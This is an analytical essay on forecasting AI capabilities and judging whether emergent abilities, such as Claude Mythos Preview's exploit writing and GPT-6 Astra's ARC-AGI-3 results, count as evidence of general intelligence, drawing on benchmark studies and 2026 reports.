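Marin avoids the problem of zero scores by fitting its trends to the probabilities that models give to the correct answers. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, the Delphi models' benchmark scores stay near chance while those probabilities improve smoothly. Marin then converts the probabilities into scores using a curve fitted to other developers' models. Forecasts would be most valuable for the most capable model in the world, but this conversion is least reliable there because its developer has no stronger models to fit the curve to.

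Patel and colleagues measure how closely a model's predictions match an expert's written solution. At every token, they check how highly the model ranked the expert's next choice and how uncertain it was, among other things. Some measures give extra weight to rare words or to points where the model was unsure. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly, so these measures change before the benchmark score does.

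The new method was tested on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, by predicting its final accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks from roughly the first eighteenth of its training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on computation. But the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and its advantage came largely from avoiding the largest errors. The test also did not include predicting the accuracy of a larger model, which is harder than extrapolating along one model's training.

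Developers can also predict a model's scores without a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 public training runs to learn the usual shapes of improvement curves. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the remaining scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Standard S-shaped curves had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss. The network also worked on tasks and model designs absent from its training data. Its uncertainty estimates were reasonable, with its 80% ranges containing the true score 77.6% of the time.

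On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, but scores in these runs varied little, and always guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of only 3.9 points. All 66 tasks were also classification tasks with a limited set of answers, which is quite different from writing a long program.

These methods are probably more useful for choosing between options than for warning of danger. Patel and colleagues could pick the better of two training datasets more than 85% of the time, using models about 100,000 times cheaper than the target model. That choice only requires ranking the options, but a safety team needs to know whether a model will pass a particular level, and a forecast that is off by a few points may not be accurate enough for that. The benchmark tests in these three 2026 papers were also retrospective, since the researchers were predicting the performance of models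 that already existed.

### Abilities that nobody trained for

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train it for this, and that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

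Anthropic asked Opus 4.6, then its best model, to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something unauthorised. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

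GPT-3's few-shot learning and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, both from OpenAI, are similar cases. The word "explicitly" matters in Anthropic's statement because the company was deliberately improving the model's programming ability, and writing an exploit is a kind of programming. Outsiders also can't check how many exploits the training data contained.

Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that a model can gain an ability it wasn't specifically trained for. It is weaker evidence that models can gain abilities nobody thought of, because Anthropic already had a test for exploits, on which its earlier models had scored close to zero.

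*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test exploit writing. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI is less sure about the model's ability to find flaws, because companies reported many more flaws after its release but were also spending much more on looking for them.

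The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly had to revise its estimate of how fast AI cyber capability is growing. It estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether these two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

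People who extrapolated these trends correctly predicted that the skill would improve, but not how soon. Researchers made the same kind of mistake in a forecasting competition that CSET describes. In 2021, they greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks in 2022, but their forecasts for the following year were much better.

As CSET points out, nobody can predict a capability that they did not think to measure. Even a familiar risk can go unmeasured for a long time. Researchers did not complete trials of whether models like GPT-4 help people plan biological attacks until almost a year after its release, and those trials found no clear benefit. Any list of surprising abilities is also incomplete, since it includes only those that somebody noticed.

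### Abilities found after release

People can discover new abilities in a finished model without changing its parameters. The best-known example is the instruction to "think step by step", which made existing models much better at mathematics. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer at once, it must fit the whole calculation into that limit, but if it writes out the steps, it can use each result in the next one. The first testers of those models underestimated them because nobody had yet thought to give them that instruction.

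Tools have a similar effect. Carlini and colleagues put Mythos Preview in a program that let it read source code, run the software, see the result and try again. A model with these tools can correct mistakes that would ruin an answer written in one attempt.

More attempts also help, especially when success is easy to check. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, a hundred attempts will produce at least one success about 87% of the time. Anthropic ran its search for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug that let attackers crash machines remotely, cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

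What a model can do depends partly on how much the user is willing to spend on running it. When AISI calculates its trend, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and it says this understates what they can do. In its simulated attacks on company networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

Developers also keep training models after the first tests. In three of ten attempts, a later version of Mythos Preview completed an AISI network attack that no model had finished before. Developers making a forecast before training would have had to anticipate all of this, including prompts and tools that other people had not yet invented.

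### Surprise as evidence

Supporters of both views cite these surprises. Those who see progress toward general intelligence take skills that training did not target as a sign that the model is becoming more capable in general. Critics concerned about opacity argue that a developer cannot have prepared for a skill it did not see coming.

But forecasting what a model can do is different from understanding how it does it. Hu and colleagues' network predicts benchmark scores fairly well without explaining how any model works. Researchers partly understand how the Pythia models copy a list, but they can't predict when a model will learn to do it in a particular training run.

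The abilities discovered after release support the opacity reading better than the failed forecasts do. Forecasts made before training go wrong partly because there is no finished model to examine. After training, the developer has every parameter and can run the model as often as the budget allows. If people still find new abilities in it months later, the model is opaque in the sense used here.

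Surprise gives less support to the view that emergent capabilities are steps toward general intelligence, because it depends on what people expected. Even a narrow ability such as three-digit addition can surprise people. Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws improved together with its skill at fixing them and at programming in general, which is more relevant. This would be equally good evidence of breadth if Anthropic had predicted the month it would happen.

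## When is a new capability evidence of general intelligence?

A new capability is evidence of progress toward general intelligence only if it is a sign of something general, and people use "general" in at least four ways.

One criterion is breadth, or doing well at many kinds of task. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) recounts how the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some seventy definitions of intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a version that sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

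Other people want to see transfer, meaning success on tasks unlike anything in training. After IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that its engineers had designed it for that quiz. He proposed a battery of new IQ tests instead, and in the harder version of his challenge the engineers could not add anything to the system to prepare it for the tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) describes this proposal and suggests that language models partly meet it, since developers are not supposed to train on the tests.

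A system might also count as general if it learns new things from little experience. François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data, so a high score is weak evidence of intelligence. An employer may consider a system general if it can do most paid work.

| Meaning of "general" | A new capability counts if | It does not count if |
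|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The model can now do another kind of task | The model only got better at an old task |
| Transfer | Nothing similar was in the training data | The training data were full of examples |
| Efficient learning | The model needed only a few examples | The model needed millions of examples |
| Economic usefulness | It lets the model do work that people pay for | Nobody would pay for the result |

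Three-digit addition slightly broadens what a model can do but is poor evidence of transfer. Few-shot learning looks like efficient learning, but GPT-3 could do it only after an enormous amount of pre-training. Whether it is efficient depends on whether pre-training counts as part of the learning or as something closer to evolution.

Dhar and colleagues think breadth is all anyone needs to measure. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a distribution of tasks. This average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Suppose a model gets 90% on translation and 10% on planning. It averages 74% if translation makes up four fifths of the tasks, and 26% if planning does.

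They also measure how success falls off as tasks get harder, since a model that fails only on the hardest tasks is more dependable than one whose failures are scattered across difficulties. Their measure is 1/S, where S is the spread of a model's successes along the scale of difficulty. As written, the formula penalises ability. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 has a larger spread than one that stops at difficulty 1, so it scores as less general. The measure makes sense only for comparing models of about the same overall ability.

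They prefer breadth mainly because it doesn't require believing in intelligence as a hidden property of the model. That helps when choosing between products. But an average over known tasks gives no reason to expect success on a new task unless the tasks have something in common.

### From many abilities to one

The inference behind the progress reading goes roughly like this:

1. A model does well at many tasks that look unrelated.
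2. Nobody trained it for most of them separately.
3. So the tasks draw on some ability that they share.
4. That ability will also help with tasks that nobody has tried.

The argument depends on step 3, but a model could instead have learned each skill separately from training text that happened to cover all of them.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains this. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests. Krakauer therefore separates the correlation, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that one ability causes it.

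Factor analysis is the usual way to measure the regularity. In its simplest form, a model's score on a test is

score = λg + e

where g is the model's level on a factor common to all the tests, λ (the loading) is how strongly this test depends on that factor, and e is everything peculiar to the test. With scores on a standard scale, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The factor accounts for λ² of the variance on each test, which is 81% for one and 64% for the other.

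Ilić and Gignac applied this method to 591 models from a public leaderboard, using twelve tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

The factor is this strong partly for mundane reasons. Many of the tests were very long, which makes scores more reliable, and models don't get tired. The tests were also rather alike. Scores in European history and US history had a correlation of 0.97, and no test measured spatial ability. Because of that gap, Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor AGI. They also leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill from training.

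A general factor describes differences between models. Suppose richer developers buy more legal text, code and mathematics, and their models learn each subject separately. Their models will still score higher on all three, and a factor analysis will find a strong general factor. It could also find one among very weak models, because the method measures how scores vary together, not how high they are.

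### Ability, size or familiar questions?

Later studies tried to identify the factor by controlling for other variables. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) controlled for model size, and *One Capability or Many?* (Krakauer and Zhu, 2026) controlled for release date, since newer models tend to be better at everything. The three studies used different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

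| Study | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Average correlation of 0.64 | 0.48, without the effect of size |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Main factor has 90% of variance | 77%, without the effect of date |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | Main factor has 74.5% of shared variance | 59.6%, without the effect of date |

The pattern weakened each time, but most of it remained. In Zhu's case, the drop is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

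Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. The thesis's own results don't support this very well. Size accounts for only 47% of the differences between models on the dominant factor. When Kearns included size in the analysis and also assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score, this factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But assuming the S-shaped relation without including size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the S-shaped relation seems to have caused it.

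It is also odd to treat size and ability as competing explanations, because developers make models larger to make them more able. Subtracting the effect of size may therefore subtract some of the ability. Zhu makes this point about release date, which stands in for better data, algorithms and training.

Krakauer thinks the general factor has been weakening as developers specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Seven models per group is very little data, and average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the groups. A test separates models less well as their scores approach the maximum, which could weaken the correlations between tests without any specialisation.

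Krakauer also sees evidence of trade-offs in what remains of the scores after the main factor is removed, because seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then have negative correlations, averaging −0.24. Most of this is probably a result of the arithmetic. When five tests depend on the factor about equally, as these do, each model's five remaining scores have to add up to roughly zero, which makes the average correlation about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not there are trade-offs. The pairs that stay positively correlated may still be informative, and they include the hardest mathematics and science tests.

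Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. One early study of 29 models found three, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight in 60 models. Zhu points out that the count depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors. It also depends on how varied the tests are, as the *ADELE technical blog* explains, and psychologists needed decades to assemble a varied enough set for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks, and attributes this partly to many of the benchmarks measuring the same thing.

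A single number can still be a good summary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one capability score and finds that it predicts benchmark results well, with exceptions for specialised models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that general capability doesn't explain. The second dimension, "Claudiness", is named after Anthropic's Claude models, which were often strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

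In tests, economic usefulness is hard to separate from other abilities. Zhu's leaderboard includes four benchmarks that are meant to resemble paid or multi-step work, though none is an actual job. They do not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu fixed in advance. An average of a model's other scores accounts for 77% of the variation in these four. Using three factors instead raises that to 81%, but the average does better with some prediction methods. A good score on one of these benchmarks therefore adds only a little information beyond the other scores.

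Leaked questions could produce a general factor as well. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that popular tests have been online for years, often with detailed solutions, and that a model that has in effect seen the exam has not demonstrated what a person taking it for the first time would. If the developers with the most web text have also collected the most leaked answers, their models will do better on every public test at once. Zhu mentions that dropping the benchmarks flagged for contamination from a related index left its ranking of models almost unchanged, which is partly reassuring. But models may have seen questions from the unflagged benchmarks too, so this isn't the same as testing them on questions they could not have seen.

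More correlations of this kind won't settle step 3. Training a model on one subject and seeing whether it improves at distant ones would help more, because that would test for sharing directly.

### "More with more" and "more with less"

Krakauer and colleagues care less about how many abilities a system has than about how it acquires them. Even a capability that is emergent in their strict sense would not be enough evidence of general intelligence. They define emergent intelligence as the use of simplified internal concepts to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy, and call this doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse-square law, under which a force or intensity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. A physicist who understands the law for gravity can apply it to electric charge with only a small change, and it works for sound too.

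A pocket calculator does "more with more". Its designers have given it efficient methods for many functions, but it has no way to detect that two of them are alike or to adapt one into a third. Adding functions makes it more capable but not more intelligent. A gifted mathematician is often poor at calculation but can see one idea in many places. Krakauer and colleagues think developers have mostly been adding functions to language models by training them toward benchmarks, and conclude that emergent intelligence in these models is unproven.

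This argument depends on a definition and a factual claim. The definition makes economy part of intelligence, and someone could reasonably reject it. Krakauer and colleagues accept that brute force can do the job of any elegant algorithm. If a system solved every problem by brute force, most people affected by it would not much care that it was inelegant. But economy matters for step 4, because an idea that covers many cases gives some reason to expect success on new ones, while a long list of separate tricks gives none.

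The evidence is mixed on the factual claim that language models lack compact, reusable concepts, or at least that nobody has shown they have them. The small overlap between the neurons for addition and subtraction fits the idea that models learn separate tricks. The helix that represents numbers fits it less well, because the same few circles are used for every number up to 99. Krakauer and colleagues themselves mention models that learned from text and could then extrapolate numerical series from physical systems. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which used tools from a distant branch of mathematics, also looks a lot like the transfer they have in mind, although we can't tell from the result alone whether the model found a deep similarity or tried a great many combinations.

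They also point to how quickly people learn from words. In one experiment, monkeys and humans could both learn a hidden rule linking pairs of symbols by trial and error, and a similar pattern of activity formed in the brain's hippocampus. A spoken explanation could produce that pattern in a human within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no language model had shown anything like this. But a written instruction also immediately changes a model's internal activity, and often its performance, without changing its parameters. Whether this is the same depends on whether the instruction teaches the model a new concept or selects one it already had, and the comparison with the monkeys doesn't show which it does.

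### An archipelago of experts

Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that most human thinking would fail this test. In a 1980 study, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who split an army into small groups to reach a fortress by several roads. When people read the story as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 found the solution.

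Experts don't do much better than non-experts outside their own field. Neurologists perform poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo. Chess masters remember positions from real games very well but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble adapting. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a huge stock of particular patterns, which looks flexible because the expert has seen so many cases.

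Kilov therefore argues that we should judge human and AI intelligence consistently. We call surgeons and chess masters intelligent although their skill is narrow and brittle, so an AI system made of millions of equally narrow skills, an "archipelago of experts", should count as generally intelligent even if no common principle connects those skills. Kilov grants that people sometimes transfer knowledge between domains, as with the inverse-square law, but thinks this is too rare to serve as the standard.

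The psychological evidence is a fair challenge to any definition that requires machines to have a talent few people show. But the tumour study also supports the other side. In one of its experiments, everyone solved the problem when told to use the story as a hint. People had trouble noticing that the analogy was relevant, but much less trouble applying it after reading a single example.

Kilov's argument depends on the premise that human general intelligence consists of expertise people have already acquired, which seems doubtful. A neurologist may be bad at cardiology but could have trained as a cardiologist, and most people also learn to drive, cook and manage money. Each area of expertise is narrow, but people can acquire new ones across many fields. An AI archipelago of narrow skills would lack that ability if it stopped growing when its developers stopped training it. It would be general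 in the sense of breadth, and probably very useful economically, but it would not meet a definition of general intelligence based on transfer or efficient learning.

On Kilov's picture, every new capability is a small step toward general intelligence because it adds another separate skill, but it doesn't help predict which skill will come next. If a shared ability underlies the skills, one surprising capability is a reason to expect others in untested areas.

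## Do the results of 2025 and 2026 show general intelligence?

Researchers were already reporting signs of general intelligence in language models in March 2023. Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had early access to GPT-4. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, they tested it on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects. They concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI, but admitted that their method was subjective and informal. They also found that it planned ahead poorly. Because they did not have full details of the training data, they could not tell how much of its success came from applying what it had learned to new kinds of problems.

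The claim was much bolder by 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run so far. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, and mentioned how many Nvidia chips Astra had needed and how many more were on the way. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* ("In fact, AGI won't arrive the way we imagine", 2026) lists Elon Musk as a third person making the claim, but Musk had forecast that by the end of 2027 AI should be able to do all work that doesn't involve physically changing the world.

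All three sell AI or the chips it runs on, but OpenAI no longer had a contractual reason to declare AGI because it had dropped the term from its revenue-sharing deal with Microsoft in April. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman also told reporters AGI had come piece by piece, not in the one big moment he once predicted. If so, calling Astra the first AGI is partly arbitrary.

Outside evaluators objected to the conclusion and to some of the numbers. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a test that OpenAI cited prominently, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement after publication. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions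 until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a similar complaint, that heavy prompt optimisation produced Astra's records.

These criticisms are mostly about the size of particular scores. Even exact scores would not settle whether Astra is general, because the answer could depend on whether generality is judged by breadth, transfer, efficient learning or economic usefulness.

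### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are a good test of transfer because no training data can contain the answers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

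An expert was closely involved in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cites Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what a strong mathematician and a model can do together, but it is hard to say how far the model would have got alone.

People seem to have done less to solve the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many directions) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*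 (2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers.

A third result shows how hard it can be to tell how much people guided the AI. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents, copies of a model that work through many steps on their own, found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied a central idea and the agents carried it out.

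The evidence extends beyond mathematics. *'Mixed feelings'* (AFP, 2026) describes how people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers in a few weeks. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. Deciphering a letter takes some knowledge of old languages and history as well as skill at finding patterns, which makes it very different from constructing an operator.

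In all these successes, a model can easily check whether it has succeeded. A proof checker rejects a faulty step, and a wrong cipher key usually produces gibberish. Thousands of agents can therefore try unlikely ideas and discard the failures. Without formal checking, errors get through more easily. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

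Some of the progress also looks more like faster searching than new ideas. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves of high rank. Rank measures how rich a curve's set of rational solutions is. The record rose from at least 29 to at least 32 through a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. It is still unknown whether ranks have an upper limit.

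The clearest comparison between familiar and new problems comes from software security. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models may have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a second version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The 39% score is still strong evidence that Astra can apply its skills to new problems, particularly since it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

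Current models have passed tests of transfer that few people would have thought possible in 2023.

### Gains that differ from field to field

Breadth is harder to judge from a few spectacular results. Comparing Astra's scores across benchmarks doesn't help much either, since some benchmarks are more difficult than others. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model, is more informative.

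| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing printed string quartets (1 is perfect) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench, professional tasks | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

If these tests all depended on one shared ability that had improved a lot, the life-science scores should have risen too, since they had plenty of room to rise. Targeted training also helps explain some of the larger gains. OpenAI says it trained Astra specifically for professional environments, so its better office work does not come from general improvement alone.

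On the Intelligence Index, an average over many tests by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If generality is an average over tasks, as Dhar and colleagues propose, the model that prompted the declaration of AGI was about as general as its predecessor and less general than a competitor.

However, Artificial Analysis soon replaced the index with a harder one. All these models are also far broader than any earlier computer program. They can do something useful in almost any subject taught at university, so they have breadth in the sense of at least some competence nearly everywhere. Whether they have it in the stricter sense, the level of a capable adult in every kind of task, is better judged by their record in paid work than by examination subjects.

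### Learning an unfamiliar game

François Chollet's criticism of ordinary benchmarks led to the ARC-AGI tests, which ARC Prize runs. They use puzzles that should be new to everyone who takes them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 public competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. Astra scored 95.0% on the same version, though the competition entries had to run offline on limited hardware.

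The third version consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured shapes and has to discover by experiment what each action does and what the goal is, then reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. Earlier in 2026, two of the best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Astra reached 62.7% with the same set-up. This rise fits the usual definition of an emergent capability about as well as anything in Wei and colleagues' original list.

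Astra's better-known score, 99.9%, comes from a different harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses, at several settings for how much the model reasons.

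| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's announcement compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW, which had repeated that comparison in its launch coverage, points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

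The gap alone probably doesn't discredit the higher score. The Provider Adapter uses features that any developer can switch on, and a person who could remember only a page of notes between moves would also play badly. The same two features don't bring every model up to Astra's level, either. On a public set of games, OpenAI found that they raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on this measure, so even Astra's lower result may be above the human average, though it comes from a different set of games.

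However, TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, an older model that had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia built. If clearing the games were proof of AGI, better software around an older model would have been enough to create it. Huxiu's essay compares a model to a set of genes, which can produce different bodies in different environments, and argues that people should measure the whole system. That seems right for deciding what a system can do. But ARC Prize wants to measure what the model itself contributes, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too.

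ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. To set a human baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

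Astra did this by turning each game into a short set of rules and making up a compact notation to track objects and plan its moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it began a maze game by writing a navigation program, then added rules for combat and for moving guards as it met them. This is relevant to the argument by Krakauer and colleagues that language models do "more with more", because building a small model of an unfamiliar world and reusing it is close to what they said nobody had shown.

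Actions are only one measure of efficiency. Astra had an immense amount of pre-training before its first game, and its run at maximum reasoning with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, and estimates that electricity equal to a brain's energy use over a 90-minute session would cost less than a cent. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn. Astra meets the efficient-learning standard in these games if efficiency is judged by experience rather than cost.

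### Work inside the laboratories

OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The launch of GPT-6 Astra gave surprisingly little evidence on this point. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work was missing. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra scored roughly 80 points lower than the model it replaced on a benchmark weighted by economic value. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means judges would prefer Astra's work in about 39% of direct comparisons.

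Better evidence came in November, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how its researchers use agents. In October, agents finished without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

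Agents' success varied widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Ease of checking can't fully explain this gap, because an agent can test code too.

The agents are already valuable to the people who use them. In a survey of 101 researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access for three months. The same researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

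Two other measurements point to rapid progress. By Anthropic's estimate, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under supervision. This estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, but it did not run a controlled experiment, and gains on well-defined tasks may not carry over to vaguer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

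Naam (2026) uses the laboratories' own data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. Extrapolating from benchmark scores suggests that the best models of 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own agents (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares matching models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

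A 12-minute limit is compatible with success on nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Agents can finish many long tasks and still fail one in five short ones if some tasks, however brief, contain an obstacle they can't get past. One objection to Naam's argument is that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, so a fair comparison should include how often researchers succeed. Even so, a company that has to check every result because one in five short tasks fails can't simply replace its staff. OpenAI's own records therefore do not show AGI by its economic definition.

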